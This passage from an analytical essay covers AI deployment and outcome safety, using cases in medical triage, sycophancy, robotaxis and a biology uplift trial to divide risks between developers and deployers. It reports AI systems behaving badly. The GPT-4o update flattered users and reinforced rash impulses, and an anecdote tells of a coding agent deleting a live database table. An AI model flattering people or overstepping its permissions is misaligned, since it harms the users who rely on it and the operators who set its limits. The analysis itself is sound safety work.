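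Hoffmann thinks the reviewers were probably influenced by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, and by anchoring, in which people start from the machine's answer and don't move far from it. She adds that it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. A reviewer who hears one recording at a time also can't see that nearly all of them are flagged. Noticing that required looking at the total, which apparently nobody did.

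The software was also at fault, unless nearly every candidate cheated. A test on recordings of honest candidates should have revealed the false matches. But an organisation may accept software with a high error rate because it expects human reviewers to catch the errors. A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers have seen the same flag.

People can also notice a mistake and still not feel free to correct it. American doctors use a tool called NarxCare, which scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. The company that provides it says the score should only inform doctors' decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can search its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score, and patients who need pain relief have had trouble getting it. A trial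 in which doctors faced no risk of prosecution would not have revealed this problem.

### Shift schedules at Starbucks

Starbucks used software that predicted how busy each store would be and assigned staff to shifts accordingly. Employees' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. This made their incomes unstable and their lives outside work hard to plan.

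This could happen without any malfunction because the software prioritized saving money and took no account of workers' need for predictable hours. More accurate forecasts might have made matters worse, since the schedules would have followed changes in demand more closely. Testing the forecasts could not have revealed the problem, but talking to a few baristas probably would have. Hoffmann recommends such consultation before deployment, as part of assessing the system's likely effects.

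Integration harm can also reach people who have nothing to do with the system. In 2016 Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. A 2024 evaluation found that officers were sent to emergency calls more slowly, arrived later and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Even if every alert had been a real gunshot, the officers sent to check them would have been unavailable for other calls. A test of the microphones could not show whether the alerts were worth the delay.

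### The chatbot alone and the chatbot with a patient

A hospital can train its nurses to use a triage assistant, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about a bad headache usually have no such training. Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured how much this difference matters in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025).

The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members could use their usual sources. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

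| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. A developer who tested only the models' medical knowledge would have reported a success rate of about 95%, 60 percentage points higher than users achieved.

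Participants left out symptoms that the model needed, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition, they often didn't include it in their answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, played by a language model, but the simulated results did not predict the failures of real people.

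The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The study measured the participants' decisions, not their health. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but they would still miss a symptom the patient left out unless they asked the right question.

*SymptomAI* (2026) tests that remedy. Its researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Americans to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot in the Fitbit app. They expected at least one version designed to ask follow-up questions to be more accurate than one that let users lead the conversation. Clinicians judged the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses. Real people supplied the symptoms, which makes the study a better test than a written exam, but a good list doesn't show that users then did the right thing.

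Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate in natural conversation than in a more artificial test. In one case, letting a model answer in its own words instead of choosing A, B, C or D could raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Better performance in conversation might narrow the gap that Bean and colleagues found, but it would still be difficult to get patients to act on good advice.

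A model can mislead even doctors, who should be better than patients at judging its answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) recruited 46 physicians whose work involved skin conditions, and each completed 16 rounds with a model's help. The invitation didn't tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. A hospital could reasonably welcome this result, but it would still need to know whether the new mistakes were more dangerous than the old ones.

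### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The following week, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which described what had gone wrong.

The update had passed its review. It did well in offline tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and gave more weight to the good results. One change had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

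OpenAI had tested whether real users liked the updated model, but not whether it was good for them. People may rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with them, even when they are angry or about to do something rash. The company acknowledged that the model could reinforce negative emotions and encourage impulsive behaviour, and that this raised mental health concerns.

OpenAI didn't publish a count of people harmed, so nobody can say how bad the outcomes were. The case is good evidence that a release process can miss a hazard even when some testers have noticed it. OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it is the public's only source on what happened inside the company.

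### Colonoscopy in Poland

Harm can also appear when people stop using a system. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied whether doctors' own skills changed after four Polish clinics introduced such software.

Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using it. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that the doctors had got used to the software and searched less carefully without it.

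Testing the software on recorded images could not detect this. Even a trial comparing patients examined with and without AI could miss it if the doctors examining both groups already depended on the AI. Without it, they would do worse than doctors who had never used it, so the AI would look more helpful than it was.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients examined with AI, a lower rate than before the software arrived. A difference in the patients or a heavier workload might explain that better than lost skill alone. The study is a good reason to check whether doctors lose skill, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline or that any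 patient developed cancer as a result.

### Positive risk balance

In all these cases, the evidence about the system looked better than the outcomes for people. The reverse is also possible, and researchers have discussed it most fully for self-driving cars.

A car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually measure this by deaths, though they should also consider injuries and perhaps property damage. The idea comes from a German government ethics commission, which decided in 2017 that licensing automated cars was unjustifiable unless they were expected to reduce harm. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a lawyer, accept a positive risk balance as a minimum, but argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024)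 that it isn't enough, mainly because a total can hide who gets hurt and how.

A system could move risk from one group to another. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen imagine automated driving that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In a region with 1,000 road deaths a year, 200 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 500 while pedestrian deaths rose to 400. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 800 to 100. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles holds that no category of road user should face more risk, even if the total falls.

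A car with a good average safety record can also behave in ways that society wouldn't accept from a human driver. Tesla had to recall software that deliberately rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Even if a study showed that rolling stops reduced injuries overall by preventing rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen think people would still see an unreasonable risk in a car that broke the law by design. The family of a pedestrian hit at a stop sign would probably not be satisfied to hear that the car had avoided collisions elsewhere.

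Rare disasters are a different problem, because the average may not include them yet. Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently, but every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same driving software. A faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many crashes at about the same time. In San Francisco, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and left a group of robotaxis stranded on a street some distance away. Millions of safe miles before such an event are weak evidence of how the fleet will cope with it.

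Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy." Suppose that older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and new cars with automatic emergency braking have 70. Turning on the computer driver in the new cars raises their total to 85. The manufacturer could truthfully claim 15% fewer crashes than the average car, even though its computer driver increased crashes by about a fifth. They cite an analysis of one driver-supervised system in which early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with automation on than off. This objection seems weaker for Waymo, whose cars had far fewer injury claims than even drivers of the newest cars.

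Some harm never appears in crash figures. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, for example by stopping in their way. Koopman and Widen say nobody definitively showed that these delays had injured anyone.

One proposal defines safety as meeting a set of constraints. These would usually include a limit on total harm, and could also prohibit certain behaviour or rule out more harm to a vulnerable group. This is a good way to keep an average from hiding important risks, but a strict constraint can also prevent the use of a system that would save lives overall. For example, a ban on any increase in pedestrian deaths would block a system that killed one more pedestrian and 1,000 fewer people in cars. Somebody has to decide how many extra deaths to accept to keep a constraint, and that decision is no easier when the constraint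 is called a safety requirement.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's researchers agree that averages aren't enough. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported far fewer injury crashes for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers, but acknowledged that a lower crash rate does not by itself establish an absence of unreasonable risk. Crash rates become available too late to inform the decision to release a system, and a company must also consider other problems that can arise in a ride-hailing service. Favarò and colleagues say that critics pose a "false choice" between overall outcomes and acceptable behaviour in single events, because a company needs evidence of both. Koopman and Widen, however, describe positive risk balance as the main criterion in Waymo's public messages about safety, which is a less careful position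 than that of its engineers.

Waymo's record with school buses is a test of that position. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In December it wrote to Waymo that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Some of these happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them.

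Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the regulator that month. The recall was a software update, and the cars stayed in service. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company kept them running.

None of the 19 passes injured anyone, so they added nothing to Waymo's rate of injury crashes. Yet a car that repeatedly fails to stop where children cross could eventually kill a child. Compliance with traffic rules is one of Waymo's twelve release criteria, so its review should have caught the problem. Either the tests didn't adequately cover the situation or the reviewers underestimated it.

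The recall supports Koopman and Widen's view that NHTSA looks for a specific defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's total benefits against its harms. A low crash rate elsewhere therefore did not excuse passing school buses.

However, the recall doesn't show that Waymo's whole service was unsafe to operate. Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, and Waymo's cars may do so less often per mile. Comparing them would require counting how often each encounters a stopped bus and how often each fails to wait. Even if Waymo's cars did better, Waymo would have less excuse for a mistake it knows about, because a successful software update corrects the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to be corrected one at a time.

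### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also cause deaths. If automated cars would reduce deaths, each year spent perfecting them before release means losing the lives they would have saved. Koopman and Widen report that Kalra and Groves (2017) popularised a version of this argument, in which cars only 10% better than human drivers would be good enough to release. The deaths caused by delay are as real as the death of a child hit by a robotaxi, though the victims are harder to identify.

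The argument is strong once there is good evidence that a large fleet saves lives, but much weaker at the beginning. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. If a new company planned to drive three million miles in its first year, human drivers would cause about 0.04 deaths over that distance. Even a perfect system could save no more than that, so waiting a year would directly cause almost no additional deaths. If a fleet drove three billion miles a year, human drivers would cause about 41 deaths over the same distance, and a system that was 10% safer would save about four people.

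Supporters of early release can answer that companies learn by driving, so delaying a small fleet also postpones the large one. The harm from postponing the large fleet could be much greater, but it depends on how much the company would learn on public roads that it could not learn otherwise, and on whether the system ever becomes as good as the company hopes. Koopman and Widen also object that the people who bear the extra risk now are not the people who may benefit later. A serious crash could also delay the technology by destroying public trust.

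In many cases a company can restrict a system rather than withhold it entirely. Waymo could have avoided the roads around schools for a few hours a day while still driving everywhere else. This would have kept most of the benefit and removed most of the danger from this fault. The case for accepting a known hazard to save lives is weakest when a company can limit the hazard and still save nearly as many lives.

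### Novices in a laboratory

A developer may also judge a model too dangerous to release without special safeguards, although nobody has measured the effect the developer fears. Frontier developers worry that language models could help inexperienced people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models helped novices with harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills.

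The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goals of each task. The main measure was how many completed a sequence of three core tasks.

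Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success much less likely, or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

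Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a moderate effect is quite possible.

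The models look much more powerful in computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The models gave these users little measurable help with the full sequence, and the developers' safety filters can't explain this because they were switched off for the trial. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models, better training, or software that connects a model to laboratory equipment may provide more help. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than the real work.

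The trial therefore weakens the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices a large advantage, but it doesn't make the safeguards unreasonable. A small increase in the chance of a deliberate epidemic could justify considerable inconvenience to legitimate biologists. That inconvenience still matters, and developers could better justify it if they knew the size of the effect. A new trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

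## Which risk factors lie with the developer and which with the deployer?

If a patient collapses after the triage assistant has rated her low urgency, the cause may be the software, how the hospital uses it, or both. Developers and deployers can each create risks to deployment safety and to outcome safety, so the risk factors fall into four groups. Some factors involve both organisations, but usually one of them makes the decision that creates the risk.

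### The developer and deployment safety

A developer's tests may be shorter than the conversations people have with a chatbot in real use. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, notes that long conversations can make a chatbot's safety training less effective, and connects this with reports of mental and physical harm among users. A test made up of single questions would miss this problem. The developer can write longer tests, but a company that deploys the chatbot may know better how long its customers talk to it.

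A developer can find weak safeguards more easily than a deployer can, because its staff can try to break them before anyone else does. For instance, the triage vendor's rule sends patients with chest pain straight to a nurse but misses a heart attack that starts as jaw pain. The hospital can add its own rule, but it may not think to do so until a patient has been hurt.

A capability that nobody has tested for goes unnoticed at first. The deployer may be the first to discover it, perhaps by connecting the model to a tool that the developer never tried. Only the developer can retrain the model, but the deployer can limit the damage by restricting what the system can access.

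The changes in an update can together affect a system's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from any one of them. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. According to a DeepLearning.AI news item, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers were told to focus on tone and style, but their instructions did not explicitly mention flattery. Although the developer knows what it has changed, its customers may be the first to notice the effects.

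Pressure to release makes all these problems worse, because testing takes time. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, competition between developers or countries tied for the highest severity of any risk, with a mean of 3.49 out of 5. Experts who said they had expertise in this risk put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%, though they may be more worried than most. A developer that delays a release to make it safer bears the whole loss from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Its employees can see the pressure, but its managers may be unable to remove it without regulation or an agreement with rivals.

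### The developer and outcome safety

A developer usually can't train a model directly on whether people's lives go better, so it trains on something easier to measure, such as a thumbs-up, which can't show whether the user regrets following the advice a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

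The triage vendor could make a similar mistake by training its assistant to match the urgency levels that nurses chose in the past. If those nurses tended to underrate heart attacks in women, the assistant would learn to do the same, and the vendor's tests would score those low ratings as correct. Only the vendor can change the training target, but the hospital might notice the consequences first if it compares what happens to men and women with the same rating.

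A product's design can also encourage people to rely on it too much. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of users made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues argued that generative AI is so close to accurate that people stop being suspicious and then miss its biggest errors. The experts as a group were less sure how much this matters. Overreliance and unsafe use came 20th of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when they chose their top concerns. A hospital can watch how its nurses use the triage assistant, but the vendor decides whether the screen shows the suggested level before or after the nurse enters her own.

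The developer also sees little of what happens after an output. Its records may include a chatbot telling someone with a headache to lie down, but they don't show whether that person woke up feeling better or died of a haemorrhage. A triage vendor might receive every rating and every correction by a nurse, yet never learn which patients got worse. It could then truthfully say that it knows of no harm. The hospital has the records of how patients fared, but the two would have to agree to share them.

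A fault in a developer's system can affect every customer, just as a software fault can affect every car in a robotaxi fleet. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. If a default behaviour seriously harmed one in a million of those users each week, that would be 500 people.

Selling the same product everywhere does help the developer find and correct faults. Suppose 200 hospitals use the triage assistant and each has one death a year because of the same fault. A hospital is unlikely to see a pattern in a single death. If the hospitals report the deaths to the developer, it could see the pattern across all 200 and then correct the fault everywhere at once.

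### The deployer and deployment safety

A deployer can use a sound product in a way its developer never intended. The hospital might let receptionists use the triage assistant for telephone calls, although the vendor tested it with nurses who could see the patient. The hospital knows it is doing this and can stop, but the vendor should still expect it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that car makers have to account for failures caused by "ordinary abuse", even where a law or contract forbids such abuse.

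The deployer's patients may also differ from those in the developer's data. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. An infectious disease specialist said that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics from those in the United States, so a tool trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist said that many patients take herbal remedies without telling their doctors, because they don't consider the remedies medicine. A tool that doesn't prompt users to enter these remedies can't warn of a dangerous combination. Another pharmacist was concerned that tools tested on Western patients often misjudge kidney function in elderly Jordanians,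 which affects the dose they need.

The interviews are evidence of what clinicians notice, but they don't measure how often patients are harmed. Some participants had used AI tools, and others were describing tools they expected to see. Still, the examples are specific enough for a hospital to check. To find the problem before it harms a patient, the developer, who knows where the data came from, would need to talk to the pharmacist, who knows about the herbal remedies.

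Another factor is giving a system more permissions than its task requires. One of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues recalled a story from social media about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The expert guessed that the loss was in the thousands of dollars, but thought the same mistake in a database of air passengers would cause mayhem. The anecdote is weak evidence, but limiting permissions is still sensible, because an agent that can only read a database can't delete anything from it. The triage assistant only needs to suggest a level, so it doesn't need permission to alter patients' records or cancel their appointments. The deployer can often remove such permissions without waiting for the vendor.

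Untrained staff may not know when to doubt a tool. A senior nurse in Jordan told Abu Assab and colleagues that she couldn't evaluate an algorithm herself but would trust one if her hospital said it was verified and safe, much as the English patient trusted the NHS. Not every organisation can do that checking. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025), an opinion piece, contrasts a multinational that has its own lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that buys a ready-made AI tool and has little capacity to oversee it. A vendor can offer both companies the same training, but each company has to give its own staff time to attend.

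A vendor's update can make the deployer's own tests out of date. A hospital that tests the triage assistant in January and accepts an update in June has not tested the version it now uses. It could keep a few hundred old cases with known outcomes and test every new version on them before nurses use it, but only if the vendor announces its updates and lets customers delay them. Testing once a year would not be enough, since a fault like GPT-4o's flattery can appear and disappear within a week.

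### The deployer and outcome safety

Automation bias depends partly on who uses the tool. Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians, and 17 worried about AI that sounds certain when it is wrong. A surgeon said you can usually detect a junior doctor's mistake from a question he forgot to ask or the hesitation in his voice. An AI system may give no such sign, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it. A doctor in his second year of emergency medicine, however, found the idea of AI advice reassuring, like having a "silent supervisor". Inexperienced staff may gain the most from a tool and also be the least able to tell when it is wrong. A hospital could test this by including a few deliberate errors in training exercises and comparing how many its junior and senior staff catch.

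A triage assistant that saves time may lead a hospital to cut staff. Suppose three triage nurses each need six minutes per patient, so together they see 30 patients an hour. With the assistant they need only four minutes, so the hospital cuts one post because two nurses can now see the same 30. On a night when the assistant stops working, those two nurses can see only 20. They may also have no time to reassess a patient who seems sicker than her rating suggests. The staff cut would not change the vendor's accuracy figures. The hospital's managers made the decision and can reverse it, but the nurses will probably notice the danger first.

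Staff also need to be able to overrule the system without fear. A senior cardiologist in Jordan pointed out that a doctor who rejects the AI's advice will have to explain himself if the patient then does badly. If he follows the advice and it is wrong, he is still responsible. American doctors who use the opioid risk score NarxCare face similar pressure. The developer can provide an override button, but only the deployer can protect the staff who use it, for example by promising not to punish a reasonable decision that turns out badly. If staff never use the button, managers should find out whether the tool is excellent or the staff are afraid to overrule it.

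People affected by a decision may have no way to appeal. Terren mentions a hiring tool that ranked applicants lower if they had attended women's colleges. A rejected applicant would see only the rejection, so she couldn't know she had a reason to complain. An appeal can correct the decision for one person and reveal an error the deployer would otherwise have missed. In the emergency department, the way to appeal could be as simple as a sign telling patients to ask for another look if they feel worse.

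The last factor is the lack of a baseline. If the hospital never counted how many patients got worse in the waiting room before it bought the assistant, it will struggle to tell whether the number has gone up. Old records may help, but they probably don't show how many hours people spent in pain. Most of the other factors can be corrected after launch, but the hospital has to measure the baseline beforehand, and the vendor can't do that for it.

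### Knowledge and control

| Factor | Whose it is | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests unlike real use | Developer, deployment | Developer knows the tests, deployer knows the use | Developer |
| Weak safeguards | Developer, deployment | Developer, and anyone who attacks them | Developer; deployer can add its own |
| Unknown capabilities | Developer, deployment | Nobody at first | Developer; deployer can restrict access |
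| Updates that change behaviour | Developer, deployment | Developer knows the change, deployer sees its effects | Developer |
| Pressure to release | Developer, deployment | Developer's employees | Developer's managers, with regulators or rivals |
| Training towards a proxy | Developer, outcomes | Developer; deployer may see the results | Developer |
| Design that invites over-reliance | Developer, outcomes | Deployer, by watching its staff | Developer |
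| No view of what follows an output | Developer, outcomes | Both | Both, by sharing records |
| One fault repeated everywhere | Developer, outcomes | Developer, if deployers report to it | Developer |
| Use outside the intended use | Deployer, deployment | Deployer | Deployer |
| A different population | Deployer, deployment | Each knows half | Deployer by limiting use, developer by retraining |
| Excessive permissions | Deployer, deployment | Deployer | Deployer |
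| Untrained staff | Deployer, deployment | Deployer | Deployer |
| Updates accepted without retesting | Deployer, deployment | Deployer, if it knows of the update | Deployer |
| Automation bias | Deployer, outcomes | Deployer, if it looks | Deployer; developer can help through design |
| Staffing cuts | Deployer, outcomes | Front-line staff | Deployer's managers |
| Staff unable to overrule | Deployer, outcomes | Front-line staff | Deployer's managers |
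| No appeal | Deployer, outcomes | Affected people | Deployer |
| No baseline | Deployer, outcomes | Deployer, before launch | Deployer |

Harm can increase without either party noticing, because the developer knows only the system and the deployer knows only the setting. Suppose the first version of the triage assistant underrates the urgency of 20 of every 1,000 seriously ill patients. Nurses catch 18 of those mistakes, so two patients are missed. A new version underrates only five, but by now the nurses trust it and catch only two of the mistakes, so three patients are missed, 50% more than before. The developer can truthfully report 75% fewer errors, and the hospital sees its nurses making far fewer corrections, which also looks like an improvement.

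To find this out, someone has to combine the vendor's error rate with how often the nurses catch errors. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered deployers primarily responsible for matching a system to its use, but also wanted developers to tell deployers clearly what a model can do and how reliable it is. The expert said developers do not do this.

The hospital and the vendor also control different risk factors. If the hospital finds that the assistant underrates small children, it can stop using the assistant for them or switch it off, but only the vendor can retrain the model. The hospital controls staffing, including how many nurses work the night shift.

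### One company in both roles

A company that both develops and deploys a model can act much faster. OpenAI built the model and ran ChatGPT, so it heard users' complaints directly and began to withdraw the update within three days. If hundreds of companies had each been running their own copy, OpenAI would have had to persuade them all to replace it.

Being both developer and deployer helps a company less with knowing what happens when people use its system. OpenAI can see what people type, but not what they do after they close the app, and running the service doesn't tell it much about the lives of its 500 million users. A taxi company that builds its own self-driving cars is in a better position, because its cars record most of what happens to them.

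As at Waymo, there is also no separate buyer to question or refuse the product. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that the routines that make a company efficient can filter out the information about risk that regulators want it to find. A separate customer has its own routines, which may filter out different information.

### Several suppliers in a chain

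Many AI products involve more than two organisations. One company may train the model, another host it, a third add a safety filter, and a fourth connect it to a customer database. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use the term "cascade" for the way such components affect one another. One component's output becomes the next one's input, so their effects can add up, cancel out or produce something that no component would have produced alone.

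They illustrate this with an imaginary mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another supplier's software classifies all this as a sign of a mental health crisis. A crisis plan then goes to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's remark about a stressful day has become a formal report to his employer, even though every component did roughly what its supplier intended.

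The same could happen in triage. Suppose the hospital adds a summarising tool that rewrites the nurse's notes in standard medical language before the assistant reads them. The tool changes "chest pain" to "thoracic discomfort", which is a good summary, but the vendor's safeguard no longer works because it searches for the words "chest pain". Both suppliers could test their own products thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

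Neumann and Singh argue that audits now mostly examine the model or one component at a time, or treat the finished application as a black box. An audit of the application might show that heart attack patients are waiting too long, but not why, so nobody would know which supplier should fix the problem. Even five components form ten pairs in which one component could interfere with the other, and some problems arise only when three components are combined.

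Publishing the model's internal workings would help only in part, because the filters and databases around it could remain secret. AI agents make the problem even harder because they may choose their tools while they work, so the chain of components that runs later may differ from the one an auditor tested.

Neumann and Singh's paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often cascades hurt people. It recommends tracking how data changes between components and testing the system in different configurations. No supplier can do this alone, since each usually sees only its own part. Whoever assembles the chain is the natural candidate to do it. In the triage example, that is the hospital once it adds the summarising tool. But suppliers may have good reasons to withhold some details. For example, a safety filter's instructions could help an attacker get round the filter.

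### Whom the experts hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three. For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of organisation or person from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median.

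Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Agreement was particularly strong on failures of AI systems themselves and on malicious use. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks, while people affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly received 2 or 3. Deployers' ratings fell between those of developers and affected people, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

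The experts' written comments give a better idea of when they would hold a deployer responsible. For cyberattacks, one put deployers first because they hold the access keys, run the networks and respond when something goes wrong. For overreliance, another said that companies that buy AI have reasons to ignore even effective precautions, and are responsible if they do. A third thought that a call centre, not its chatbot's maker, should look after the workers the chatbot replaces. For the loss of human autonomy, by contrast, one expert raised developers to the highest rating because their design decisions come before everyone else's. These are individual views that the panel as a whole may not share.

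One expert objected to giving regulators a high rating, comparing it to holding judges responsible for crimes. The expert thought regulators should make the right organisation deal with the risk rather than deal with it themselves.

The ratings warrant caution for several reasons. The researchers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. People who are worried about AI may have been more willing to do so. Others joined through a public form or professional contacts. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. About 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the developers whom the panel held most responsible had little influence on the ratings. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri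 and colleagues say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

A bigger problem is that one number had to cover who should act, who is able to act, and whose failure to act would cause the harm. For the triage assistant, these answers can differ. The hospital should protect children from bad ratings, but only the vendor can retrain the model. The experts were also thinking about broad risks to society over five years. Most of them would probably agree that the developer of a language model has the main responsibility for keeping it from helping terrorists, but that doesn't mean the same developer should make sure a small hospital has enough nurses.

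### Passing the blame

Dividing the factors neatly between developer and deployer may make it easier for each to blame the other. After a death in the waiting room, the vendor can blame the nurse for not catching the software's mistake, and the hospital can blame the vendor for the mistake itself. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many organisations share a responsibility that nobody has it in practice.

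One answer is that responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100%. If the patient would have lived as long as either the software or the nurse got it right, the vendor and the hospital each failed to prevent her death, and neither failure reduces the other. Saeri and colleagues favour this kind of defence in depth, with the main responsibility left to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and everyone else adding to their protections rather than replacing them. This works only if each side plans for the other to fail. If the vendor relaxes its standards because a nurse will check, and the hospital lets the nurse hurry because the vendor has tested the software, the two layers may protect patients no better than one.

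The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes starting with the harm instead of the components. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on a flood control system, because the obvious failure was a broken levee. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. A hospital that followed the essay's advice would start with a heart attack patient who waits too long, then trace the delay back through the software, the night shift and the shortage of doctors. The essay would require deployers to assess and reduce the risks of their own uses, but not every risk of the underlying model. This division is fair to the hospital, because it can't inspect the model but chose to use it on these patients and can stop at any time.

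The essay also argues that leaving the work to developers and deployers often amounts to self-regulation. It recommends bringing in outsiders chosen for their independence, their expertise, their ability to do the work and how well they represent the people affected. A good example is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation whose experts identify images of child abuse. It shares digital fingerprints of the images with technology companies, which can then find and remove copies. The companies don't each have to decide what counts as abuse or build their own system. Few other kinds of AI harm have an organisation like this, and the essay acknowledges that efforts to build such expertise outside the industry are still far too small.

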